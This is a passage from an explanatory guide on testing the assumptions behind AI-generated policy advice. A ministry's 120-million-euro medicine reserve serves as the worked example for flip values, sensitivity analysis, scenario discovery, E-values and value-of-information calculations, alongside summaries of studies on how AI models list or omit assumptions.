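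The controlled experiments that Artner and colleagues describe tested other methods:

- A study published in 2000 had military analysts test hypotheses in a structured way. Accuracy improved markedly in one experiment and hardly at all in the other.
- In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which analysts compare the evidence against several explanations at once. It reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.
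- Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported in 2005 on two experiments in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate.
- Academic studies of appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's view, found that this did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions. It sometimes made them more confident in the view they already held.

None of these studies tests the key assumptions check. The devil's advocate studies come closest, because they also examine attempts to make people doubt their beliefs. They suggest that a group that challenges an assumption only as a formality can become more attached to it. But arguing against a whole position is different from listing its assumptions, so the result may not apply to the check.

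A good experiment would give two groups of officials the same briefings, some containing planted false premises, and ask only one group to run the check. It would need to count the true premises that officials wrongly rejected as well as the false ones they found, because a ministry that learned to doubt everything would catch every error but also turn down purchases it ought to make.

#### The case for using the check anyway

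Many analysts complain that structured techniques take too long, especially for short papers with tight deadlines. Advocates respond that using the techniques early saves time later in editing and in reaching agreement with colleagues. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson reply to Tetlock's finding that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one.

Heuer and Pherson also argue that a technique has *face validity* if it targets a known weakness in human thinking and appears to overcome it. That is a reason to try a technique, but an experiment would still need to test whether it does overcome the weakness. Artner and colleagues suggest that the agencies have had good experience with these techniques, since they have devoted money and staff to them. However, the team's 2014 interviews indicated that none of the agencies concerned was routinely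 measuring how the techniques affected the quality of analysis.

The strongest defence of these techniques is that they make an argument easier to inspect. A reader who can see the assumptions can replace one and work out what follows. For a ministry with an AI briefing, this matters more than whether the exercise makes its participants better forecasters. The ministry needs a reasonably complete list of premises to test in other ways, and it can judge the list partly by whether it includes premises the briefing left out. There is too little evidence to say how often it will. Still, an hour spent on the list is a small commitment compared with a purchase of 120 million euros.

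### AI systems as authors of the list

An AI system can list assumptions much faster than a committee can. In 2025 Scott Roberts built a tool that ran the check on a finished report by the company Strider about North Korean IT workers. *Key Assumptions Check* summarises his trial. The report was too long for his setup, so the program split it into pieces, asked GPT-4 to identify the assumptions in each, then merged the answers and removed duplicates.

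The model listed about 30 assumptions of "varying quality". Roberts thought it had identified assumptions well but had often missed evidence in other parts of the report. It could list a claim as an assumption even when another section supported it.

This was one trial on one report, with no expert list for comparison, so it can't show how many assumptions the model missed. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and many current models can read a whole report at once, which removes the need to divide it. The length of the list would still be a problem, because a ministry with time for only five checks would need a way to rank 30 candidates.

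#### Giving models structured techniques

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models produce better hypotheses when given techniques that analysts use. The study gave 15 models 988 cases drawn from sources such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 techniques adapted from a handbook by Pherson and Heuer. Another AI system compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to rate the models. The resulting ranking agreed closely with one based on 1,500 comparisons by human experts, though less closely in biomedicine.

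The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the average change was almost zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. These changes are large, since the best and worst models were only about 360 points apart without help. Weaker models were no more likely to benefit than stronger ones.

Zhong and colleagues found one possible cause in the models' working notes. Some models generated many ideas while applying the techniques, then left most of them out of the final answer. If models also do this when listing assumptions, the ministry should ask for the working list as well as the final one. But the experiment scored hypotheses, not lists of assumptions, so it only shows that a ministry can't assume that telling a model to use a structured technique will improve its output.

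#### Assumptions that advisers leave out

A ministry would benefit most if its adviser volunteered the assumptions behind its advice. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) measured how often 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic do this in one technical task, writing programs that predict risk from past records.

In one version, the records described calls to a child-protection hotline. Staff had *screened in* some children, which led to an investigation and family services, and *screened out* the rest. To decide on a new call, staff need to know how likely the child is to be reported again if they do not intervene. But the records of screened-in children show what happened after the family received help. A program trained on all the records can therefore classify a child whom the services protected as one who was never in much danger.

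One solution is to train the program only on screened-out children, which gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. The main one is that, among children with identical records, staff did not screen in those at greater risk. Suppose instead that 100 children have identical records, and staff screened in the 50 whose callers sounded most alarmed. Without help, 40% of those 50 would have been reported again, compared with 20% of the others. The true risk without help is 30% for the whole group, but a program trained on the screened-out children predicts 20%. A second assumption is that staff screened out some children of every kind for which the program will make predictions. Otherwise, it has no relevant cases to learn from.

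Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on cases without intervention and explained why. They then recorded whether each response named any of the assumptions that this procedure requires. Naming one specific assumption was enough, and the response did not have to discuss whether it was plausible. A vague mention of bias did not count. An AI judge scored the responses and, for the older models, agreed with one of the researchers on 137 of 144.

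| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Healthcare | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Job training | 0.6% | 16.0% |
| All three | 2.4% (13 of 534) | 21.1% (95 of 450) |

The newer models did better, but nearly four in five of their responses still named no assumption. Much of the improvement in child protection came from one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses. The other four models did so in 25 of 120 responses combined.

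These figures probably understate what the models can do when asked. The request specified the procedure and did not ask for its assumptions, so a model may have treated the method as settled. The study measured the assumptions that models state unprompted, which still matter to an official who reads a recommendation and asks nothing further. The study concerned computer code in a specialised setting, and models might state more or fewer assumptions in ordinary policy advice.

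Other results from Zhang and Coston suggest that models often fail to apply relevant knowledge. When the request did not mention the problem with past records, only 23% of the newer models' programs for child protection corrected it. Another 57% of responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct it in the program. When the request described in ordinary language how the intervention could affect later outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the newer models wrote a suitable program in 448 of 450 responses across the three settings. The older models did so only about half the time.

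The medicine reserve recommendation could have the same problem. Suppose the adviser based its 30% estimate on six shortages in 20 years. Five came in the first ten years, when the ministry's price cap drove suppliers away. The ministry then lifted the cap, and there has been one shortage in the ten years since. That record suggests a chance of about 10% under the current policy. If so, the net benefit is 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.60 − 120 = −60, and the ministry should not buy. An adviser that counted the shortages correctly could still fail to list the assumption that past policy didn't affect them. Officials who remember the cap should mention it in their request, and those who don't can ask the adviser which past decisions might have affected its figures.

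## Testing whether the recommendation flips

Once the ministry has listed the doubtful premises, it can calculate a flip value for each numerical one. This is the value at which the best option changes while the other inputs stay fixed. Analysts also call it a threshold or break-even value.

### Solving for the flip value

Buying and not buying are equally good when the net benefit is zero, which happens when p × L × r equals C. To find one input's flip value, the ministry keeps the adviser's estimates of the other three and solves for the fourth. For the chance of a shortage:

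p = C / (L × r) = 120 / (1,000 × 0.60) = 0.20

| Input | Adviser's estimate | Not buying is better if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a shortage | 0.30 | below 0.20 |
| L, loss in a shortage | 1,000 | below 667 |
| r, share of the loss prevented | 0.60 | below 0.40 |
| C, price | 120 | above 180 |

If a formula is too complicated to rearrange like this, an official can find the flip value by trial. At p = 0.30 the net benefit is +60 and at p = 0.10 it is −60, so the flip value lies between the two. The official tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats until the answer is precise enough. Here the first midpoint, 0.20, happens to be exactly the flip value.

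The inputs p, L and r would each have to fall by a third on its own to flip the recommendation, because the ministry multiplies them together and the product has to drop from 180 to 120. We therefore can't use distance from the flip value to tell which of the three is most fragile, but they differ a great deal in how likely they are to fall that far. The loss, L, can't plausibly be below 800, so it never reaches its flip value of 667, while the chance of a shortage, p, is as likely to be 0.10 as 0.50. The ministry needs a plausible range for each input as well as its flip value.

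Flip values also change when the list of options changes. If the list includes the manufacturer's offer to hold a stock, which costs 60 and prevents 55% of the loss, doing nothing is best only when the chance of a shortage is below 0.11, rather than below 0.20.

### Changing one input at a time

In a *one-way sensitivity analysis*, the analyst moves one input across its plausible range, records the result, puts the input back and goes on to the next. The *swing* is the difference between the highest and lowest net benefit that an input produces. For the medicine reserve:

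| Input | Net benefit at its two possible values | Swing | Chance that it crosses its flip value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, price | −320 and +80 | 400 | 0.05 |
| p, chance of a shortage | −60 and +180 | 240 | 0.50 |
| r, share of the loss prevented | −15 and +78.75 | 93.75 | 0.20 |
| L, loss in a shortage | +24 and +96 | 72 | 0 |

A *tornado diagram* draws each swing as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top. A vertical line at zero makes the diagram more useful for choosing checks, because only inputs whose bars cross the line can reverse the recommendation by themselves. Without the line, a reader can easily give too much weight to a bar's length. A bar running from +10 to +500 would be at the top of this diagram, but buying would still be the best option at every point along it.

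The price ranks first by swing, ahead of the chance of a shortage in second, but only third by the chance of crossing the flip value. Swing depends on the two extreme values but not on how probable they are, and a price of 500 would be ruinous but has only a 5% chance of being right. The chance of crossing is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out how much the ministry would lose by choosing wrongly.

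The ranges matter as much as the formula. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) note in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that tornado diagrams seem to be a common way to present one-way results in medicine. They describe these diagrams as moving each assumption by a fixed amount in either direction. If the ministry moved every input by 20%, p, L and r would each have a swing of 72, the price would have the smallest swing, 48, and no bar would cross zero. The ministry would conclude that the recommendation was safe and that the price mattered least, because a uniform 20% range leaves out the possibility that the contract price is 500.

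A range can also be too narrow because somebody wanted a tidy result. If the adviser reports that the chance of a shortage lies between 0.25 and 0.35, the recommendation passes the test, but only because of an unchecked range. The ministry should set the ranges from its own records or from experts where it can.

### Errors that do harm only together

Suppose all four of the adviser's estimates are slightly too favourable, so that the chance of a shortage, the loss and the share prevented are each 10% lower than estimated and the price is 10% higher. The net benefit is then 0.27 × 900 × 0.54 − 132, or about −0.8, and the ministry should not buy. The tornado diagram showed no reversal even with changes of 20%, because it varied only one input at a time.

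Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) uses geometry to argue that one-way analysis leaves most combinations untested. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube, with the best estimates at its centre and each side running from an input's lowest plausible value to its highest. Moving only one input to an extreme leads to the middle of a face. All such points lie on a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube. The corners, where all three inputs are extreme, lie outside it.

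The proportion shrinks quickly as inputs are added. It is 31% for the ministry's four inputs but only 0.25% for ten, so changing one of ten inputs at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. The tests actually cover even less than these figures suggest, because they follow only the lines through the centre of the sphere.

The argument shows how much a one-way analysis leaves out, but not that the recommendation flips in the part left out. For some formulas the omission is harmless. Saltelli and colleagues accept that one-way analysis is adequate for a linear model, in which changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The analyst still has to add the separate effects to get the joint one. If storage costs an unexpected 30 and delivery an unexpected 40, buying keeps a positive net benefit after either increase alone, but the two together reduce it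 from +60 to −10.

Few published models are so simple. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten, yet about a third of the papers changed one input at a time in their sensitivity analysis. Analysts like this method partly because they know which input caused each change in the result. A less respectable reason is that a full analysis may produce an embarrassingly wide range of outcomes. The ministry's 16 combinations run from −472 to +297.5, which is hard to report to a minister who has been promised a clear answer.

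### Searching for the combinations that fail

Testing combinations of inputs can produce thousands of results, too many to act on one by one. *Scenario discovery*, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in a 2010 paper, searches the results for a short description of the conditions under which a plan fails.

1. The analysts decide what counts as failure. For a recommendation, the natural definition is that another option would have been better.
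2. They run the model on many combinations of inputs spread across the plausible ranges, and mark each run as a failure or a success.
3. An algorithm looks for a *box*, a set of limits on some of the inputs that encloses mostly failures. A typical algorithm starts with all the runs and trims a thin slice from the edge of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest concentration of failures. It then repeats the step.

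Analysts judge a box by its *coverage*, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its *density*, the share of runs inside it that are failures. They also want it to be easy to understand, which usually means limiting only a few inputs. These aims conflict. In an example from EMA Workbench's software guide *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 runs were of interest. The first box held 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density was 100%. But it missed the other 44 and limited six inputs.

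The ministry's problem is small enough to work through by hand. Buying is the worse option in 12 of the 16 combinations, and all 12 fall into two boxes, "the chance of a shortage is 0.10" and "the price is 500". Each box covers eight of the failures, with four in both, so by count they look equally important. Weighted by probability, however, the first box accounts for 95% of the chance that buying is a mistake and the second for about 10%. Scenario discovery usually spreads its runs evenly across the ranges, so counting failed runs doesn't give the probability of failure.

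The share of the loss prevented, r, appears in neither box, although it had a 20% chance of reversing the recommendation in the one-way analysis. It could do so only because that analysis fixed the chance of a shortage at 0.30, which is an average rather than one of the possible true values. If the true chance is 0.50 and the price is 100, buying is best even when the reserve prevents only 35% of the loss. If the chance is 0.10, buying is a mistake even when the reserve prevents 66.25%. So r matters only while the ministry is unsure about the chance of a shortage. A one-way analysis can therefore exaggerate an input's importance as well as miss it.

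#### Two applications by RAND

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two uses of the method. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California, adopted a long-range plan that did not account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases, varying six uncertain factors. The plan failed in 120 of them, which RAND defined as a total cost at least 20% above the original estimate.

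Three conditions together explained the high costs: a drop of at least 10% in rain and snowfall, a drop of at least 3% in the share of it reaching underground reserves, and larger-than-expected climate effects on imported water. The RAND researchers concluded that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three occurred. Testing each condition separately would therefore have made the plan look safer than it was. The agency chose a revised plan with regular reviews and some extra early investment. That plan failed in 25 cases. The test shows the conditions under which the original plan would overspend, but finding a better plan required comparing it with others.

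The second study compared two options from the start, so it is closer to a flip test. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and one concern was whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran its model on thousands of combinations of 17 inputs and found that the answer depended most on two of them: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay.

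The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and they estimated that the guarantee would be costly. According to Lempert and colleagues, assuming almost any other level of payment would have reversed that conclusion. A reader could have checked every attack statistic in the official estimates and still missed the premise that determined their conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee, and by RAND's own assessment, its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

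### Flip values in medical guidelines

Medicine provides the fullest published example of flip testing recommendations. Panels that write treatment guidelines often draw on dozens of trials of differing quality and need to know which ones to examine more closely. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) ask how large the bias in each body of evidence would have to be to change the decision, and what the new recommendation would be.

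Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, applied a faster version of the method to two guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments. Both guidelines used *network meta-analysis*, which combines trials of many treatments to compare them, even when no trial has compared a given pair directly. For example, a trial of A against B and a trial of B against C together allow an indirect comparison of A with C.

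GRADE, the usual system for assessing such evidence, rates its quality from high to very low. Phillippo and colleagues object that a quality rating doesn't show whether the recommendation depends on the evidence. Influential evidence deserves careful scrutiny, but poor evidence is of little concern if it doesn't affect the choice.

The method tests one estimate at a time. Holding the rest of the evidence fixed, the analyst calculates how far the estimate could move in each direction before a different treatment would be recommended. The range between these two points is the *invariant interval*, within which the recommendation stays the same. Some estimates have no limit on one side, because moving them that way only makes the recommended treatment look better. Clinical experts then judge whether the true value could plausibly lie outside the interval because of chance, bias or differences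 between the patients studied and those the guideline is for.

#### Social anxiety

The first guideline covered 41 treatments and 100 studies. The most effective treatment was group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with phenelzine, an antidepressant. It reduced symptoms by 1.68 standard deviations compared with placebo, and a difference of 0.8 counts as large. The 41 treatments form 820 possible pairs, and trials had directly compared 84 of them.

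The smallest change that would alter the recommendation was 0.46, in one comparison between the winning treatment and a rival, and it would make cognitive therapy the new recommendation. In only five of the 84 comparisons would a change of less than 0.8 alter the recommendation, and cognitive therapy was the replacement in all five. Phillippo and colleagues judged that the other 79 would have to be wrong by an unrealistic amount to alter it. A panel with little time could therefore concentrate on checking those five.

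The method can also test an error that affects many estimates at once. Trials may exaggerate the benefit of talking therapies, for example, because participants know whether they are receiving one. The recommendation would change only if the exaggeration were at least 1.54 standard deviations, which would mean that most of these therapies did harm.

#### Migraine

The second guideline compared eight options for preventing migraine, using 11 studies. A treatment qualified if it prevented at least half a headache day per month compared with placebo and came within half a day of the most effective treatment. Propranolol, topiramate and amitriptyline met both criteria.

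This recommendation was much more fragile. One further option, listed as propranolol/nadolol, would join the list if it prevented just 0.09 more headache days per month, or about two hours. Sampling error alone could easily account for that much. But the direction of a plausible error matters as well as its size, and bias probably couldn't account for this one. Bias tends to make a treatment look better in trials than it is, and this treatment would have to be better than it looked.

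Only two of the 11 studies had results that could plausibly change enough to remove a drug from the list. One of them had a high risk of bias because patients dropped out, so it is the obvious study to examine first. The panel would not have identified it from the GRADE ratings, which showed no relationship with the size of the thresholds.

#### Limits and later use

A threshold can be calculated objectively, but someone still has to judge whether an error of that size is plausible. The two examples ranked treatments by effectiveness alone, whereas NICE also considered cost in its actual recommendations. Phillippo and colleagues could solve for thresholds directly only when the economic model was simple. The studies of both guidelines show which evidence a panel should examine, but they don't show that panels that use the method write better guidelines.

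Researchers have continued to use threshold analysis. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations*, a study of accidents among children under five, found that the recommendation for preventing falls was robust, but that a small change in the evidence could alter the one for preventing poisoning. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* used the method instead of GRADE. GRADE has also developed its own thresholds, which *GRADE Guidance* (2025) recommends for judging how large a benefit or harm is. Those thresholds don't measure how far an estimate could move before another treatment became best.

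### Flip values for a hidden cause

Sometimes the doubtful premise is that one thing causes another. Suppose the adviser used hospital records to estimate that a reserve prevents 60% of the loss. In past shortages, patients at hospitals with reserves were 0.40 times as likely to go without treatment as patients elsewhere. But hospitals with reserves may be richer, and may have used their money to protect patients in other ways. Wealth would then be an *unmeasured confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome but is missing from the data.

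The *E-value* is the flip value for such a hidden cause. It is the minimum strength of association that the confounder would need to have with both the reserve and the outcome to explain away the whole difference. The formula uses the risk ratio, RR, which here is 0.40. A ratio below 1 has to be inverted first, which gives 2.5:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.5 + √(2.5 × 1.5) = 4.44

Wealth could explain the entire difference if it were linked by a risk ratio of 4.44 both to having a reserve and to getting treatment. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

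The recommendation can flip even if the reserve still has some effect. Not buying becomes the better choice once the reserve prevents less than 40% of the loss, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.60. A confounder therefore only has to account for the gap between 0.40 and 0.60, a factor of 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.37. An official who saw only the usual E-value of 4.44 would be too confident, because a confounder far too weak to eliminate the effect could still reverse the recommendation.

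#### How AI models handle E-values

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this analysis. The researchers took four published medical studies that reported a total of 11 E-values. They gave each model the causes, outcomes, measured confounders and effect sizes, and asked for an E-value without supplying the formula. The models were ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

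ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini matched all 11 published values. DeepSeek got every one wrong, by up to 0.23. These errors are small, but there is little reason to accept any when the arithmetic takes seconds on a calculator. The formula also needs care, because Xiang and colleagues print a single version for all risk ratios. For a ratio of 0.80 it gives 1.2, although the study they drew on had correctly reported 1.81.

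The models also had to say whether an unmeasured confounder was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain the result. Five of the 11 cases show the pattern:

| Case | E-value | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial pollutants and high blood pressure | 4.25 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Smoking and lung scarring | 3.69 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
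| A smoker in the household and lung scarring | 1.83 | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| A dementia drug and survival | 1.39 | Possibly | Highly likely | Highly likely | Possibly |
| Weight loss and back pain | 1.32 | Possibly | Highly likely | Possibly | Possibly |

DeepSeek's answer was "possibly" in all 11 cases, which doesn't help anyone make a decision. The other three models' answers broadly followed the size of the E-value. Xiang and colleagues count this as success, but a simple rule that treats large E-values as reassuring and small ones as worrying would produce much the same answers. An E-value of 3.69 is reassuring only if no cause that strong exists in the setting, and the experiment did not independently establish whether one did.

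Each model suggested three specific confounders per study, which is more useful for verification because a checker can look them up. For lung scarring, all four models named genetic susceptibility and workplace exposure to dust or other hazards, neither of which the original study had measured. Four studies are too few to show how often a model would miss the confounder that mattered.

### The weightiest criterion may not decide the choice

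Some recommendations come from scores instead of money. In *multi-criteria analysis*, the decision-maker gives each criterion a weight, scores every option on each criterion, and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose the ministry has decided to buy and is choosing between suppliers A and B, with scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B | Weight at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
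| Reliability | 0.50 | 8 | 7 | below 0.29 |
| Price | 0.30 | 4 | 8 | above 0.35 |
| Delivery speed | 0.20 | 9 | 4 | below 0.15 |

Supplier A wins by 7.0 to 6.7. Each entry in the last column comes from changing one weight and adjusting the other two in proportion, so that the total stays at 1. Reliability has the largest weight, but that weight could fall by two-fifths before the choice changed. Raising the weight on price by just 0.05 would make B the winner. The suppliers are nearly equal on reliability and far apart on price, so the choice is more sensitive to the weight on price.

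If an official asked the adviser for its most important criterion, it would answer "reliability", and the official might spend an hour debating the wrong weight. Since weights are value judgments, the minister could more usefully consider whether price deserves a weight of 0.30 or 0.35.

Errors in the scores work differently because their effect depends on the weights. One point on reliability changes a supplier's total by 0.5, compared with 0.3 for price and 0.2 for speed. A would lose if its reliability score fell from 8 to below 7.4, or if its price score fell by more than a full point. The ministry might therefore debate the weight on price but check the score for reliability, if an error of more than 0.6 in that score is plausible.

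### Recommendations given only in words

Many recommendations contain no formula or scores, but we can still ask a question that Lempert and colleagues suggest: what would we need to believe to reject option A and choose option B instead?

Suppose the adviser recommends keeping the reserve in one central warehouse instead of in regional hospitals, because a single site is cheaper and lorries can reach every hospital quickly. The official can proceed as follows:

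1. *Name the best alternative*, which here is to store the medicine in the hospitals.
2. *Ask what would make it better.* One answer is that patients would come to harm before a lorry arrived.
3. *Turn the answer into a quantity.* If doctors say that patients can safely miss two days of treatment, the flip value for the delivery time is 48 hours.
4. *Compare the flip value with the worst plausible case.* If the slowest delivery takes 12 hours, it doesn't matter exactly what "quickly" meant. If snow can close a mountain road for three days, the premise needs a check.
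5. *Combine failures that seem harmless separately.* The warehouse might take 30 hours to release the stock, and a road might be closed for 24. Patients could cope with either delay, but not with both.

The test most often fails at the third step. If the briefing says that a shortage is "likely", one official may read this as 55% and another as 90%. If the flip value is 70%, they will disagree about whether the premise supports the recommendation, perhaps without noticing. An official can ask the adviser for a number, but that number may be no better founded than the word it replaces.

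The test is also hard to apply when a recommendation rests on several partial reasons. An adviser might favour the central warehouse because it is cheaper, easier to guard and simpler to audit. Without weights or a common unit, two sensible officials can disagree about whether it would still be the best choice if it were no easier to guard. They can assign rough scores to find out where they disagree, but not to determine who is right.

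For the warehouse, calling the haulage company about winter deliveries would be a better use of time than giving the adviser the altered premise, which would test only the adviser's behaviour.

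## The value of information from a check

Flip values show which inputs could reverse the recommendation, but one reversal might save the ministry hundreds of millions of euros and another almost nothing. Before paying for a check, the ministry needs to estimate how much it would gain from knowing the result.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows how to value an experiment before running it. For each possible result, the decision-maker works out which option would be best after seeing it. They then average the payoffs of those best options, weighting each by the probability of the result. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this *preposterior analysis* because it happens before the experiment but uses the beliefs the decision-maker would hold afterwards. The experiment is worth running if the average exceeds the payoff from choosing immediately by more than the experiment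 costs.

Information is therefore worth what it adds to the expected payoff by allowing a different choice.

*The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024) traces the idea of valuing information to a note that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926, and credits Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* with the term "clairvoyance". Suppose a clairvoyant offers to tell the ministry the true value of one input. The value of that information is the most the ministry should pay for the answer.

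### Three formulas

The formulas for the value of information use these symbols:

- *d* is an option, here buying or not buying.
- *θ* (theta) stands for all the uncertain inputs together, here p, L, r and C.
- *NB(d, θ)* is the net benefit of option d when the inputs have the values θ.
- *φ* (phi) is the input, or group of inputs, that the ministry checks.
- *x* is the result of an imperfect check, such as a study's finding.
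- *E[ ]* is the expected value of whatever is inside the brackets. A vertical bar means "given", so E[NB(d, θ) | φ] is the expected net benefit of option d once the ministry knows φ.
- *max over d* means the figure for whichever option is best.

The *expected value of perfect information*, EVPI, is the expected gain from learning every input before choosing:

EVPI = E[max over d of NB(d, θ)] − max over d of E[NB(d, θ)]

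The *expected value of partial perfect information*, EVPPI, is the gain from learning only φ:

EVPPI = E[max over d of E[NB(d, θ) | φ]] − max over d of E[NB(d, θ)]

The *expected value of sample information*, EVSI, is the gain from seeing only the result x:

EVSI = E[max over d of E[NB(d, θ) | x]] − max over d of E[NB(d, θ)]

All three formulas subtract what the ministry can expect if it chooses now. They differ in what the ministry knows when it chooses. None of the results can be negative, because the ministry can always ignore the information and choose as before.

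A study of the chance of a shortage can't be worth more than knowing that chance exactly, which in turn can't be worth more than knowing all four inputs. *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2017) points out that perfect information is unattainable, so its value only sets an upper limit on what research is worth. The ministry can therefore reject any check that costs more than its EVPPI without asking how accurate the check would be.

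### Each input of the medicine reserve

If the ministry chooses now, it buys the reserve and expects a net benefit of 60 million euros. Suppose it could first learn p, the chance of a shortage, while the other inputs stayed uncertain:

1. If p is 0.10, buying has an expected net benefit of 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.60 − 120 = −60. The ministry doesn't buy, and gets 0.
2. If p is 0.50, buying has an expected net benefit of 0.50 × 1,000 × 0.60 − 120 = +180. The ministry buys.
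3. The two values are equally likely, so before learning p the ministry expects 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 180 = 90.
4. Without the information it expects 60, so the EVPPI of p is 90 − 60 = 30.

The calculation for the other inputs works the same way. If the price is 500, which has probability 0.05, the ministry declines to buy and gets 0. Otherwise the price is 100 and the ministry buys and gets 80. The average is 0.95 × 80 = 76, so the EVPPI of the price is 16. For the share of the loss prevented, the average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 78.75 = 63, so its EVPPI is 3. The loss from a shortage has an EVPPI of 0, because buying is best whether the loss is 800 or 1,200.

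There is a shortcut, which also explains the results. The EVPPI equals the probability that the answer changes the choice, multiplied by the average amount that the change saves:

| Input | Value that reverses the choice | Probability | Amount saved | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a shortage | 0.10 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 |
| C, price | 500 | 0.05 | 320 | 16 |
| r, share of the loss prevented | 0.35 | 0.20 | 15 | 3 |
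| L, loss in a shortage | none | 0 | – | 0 |

The share of the loss prevented is four times as likely as the price to reverse the choice, but checking it is worth less than a fifth as much. If the reserve prevents only 35% of the loss, buying it would lose the ministry just 15, whereas buying at a price of 500 would lose it 320. The price had a bigger swing than the chance of a shortage, but checking the price is worth only about half as much because a price of 500 is so unlikely.

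If the ministry learned all four inputs, it would buy only when the chance of a shortage was 0.50 and the price was 100, a combination with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Its expected net benefit would then be 0.50 × 1,000 × 0.60 − 100 = 200, and otherwise it would be 0. The average is 0.475 × 200 = 95, and subtracting the 60 expected without this information leaves an EVPI of 35.

The single-input values add up to 49, more than 35, because they overlap. A ministry that has already learned that a shortage is unlikely won't buy at either price, so it gains nothing by also learning the price.

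### A study that is sometimes wrong

In practice, the ministry can get only imperfect information about the chance of a shortage. It might commission a study of the supply chain that reports the chance as either "high" (0.50) or "low" (0.10). Suppose the study reports the true value 80% of the time, whichever value is true.

The two values started out equally likely, so the ministry should be 80% sure of whichever one the study reports:

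- *After a "high" report*, buying has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × (−60) = 132. The ministry buys.
- *After a "low" report*, buying has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × (−60) = −12. The ministry doesn't buy, and gets 0.

The two reports are equally likely, so the ministry expects 66 with the study and 60 without it. The EVSI is therefore 6, a fifth of the value of knowing p for certain. The study is worth less because a "low" report saves the ministry an expected 12, instead of the 60 it would save if the report were certain to be right. There is still a 20% chance that the ministry is giving up a purchase worth 180.

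With a slightly worse study, nothing would be left. At 75% accuracy, a "low" report lowers the estimated chance of a shortage to 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20, which is exactly the flip value. At 70% it lowers the estimate only to 0.22, and the ministry should still buy. A study with an accuracy between 50% and 75% is therefore worth nothing here, even though its findings would be real evidence. Above 75%, each extra percentage point adds 1.2 million euros:

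| Accuracy of the study | EVSI |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 100% | 30 |

The value of a check depends on the kind of error it makes as well as how often it errs. Suppose an official reading the supply contract in a hurry would miss the clause that raises the price to 500 one time in five, but would never imagine a clause that isn't there. The chance of finding the clause is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and finding it saves 320, so the reading is worth 12.8, or 80% of the EVPPI of the price. The study of shortages is also right 80% of the time but keeps only 20% of the value, because it can lead the ministry to reject a good purchase, which the official's reading can't do.

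If the ministry asks a consultant for the study, it should therefore ask how often the consultant's past assessments of low or high risk proved right, because a weak study may not be worth buying even if the topic is important.

### The chance of a reversal is not enough

Medical researchers developed ways to measure the chance that an uncertain input changes a decision. Doubilet, Begg and colleagues (1985), in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using Monte Carlo simulation*, gave each input a probability distribution and ran the decision model many times with values drawn from those distributions. The method lets an analyst vary all the inputs at once and count how often each option comes out best.

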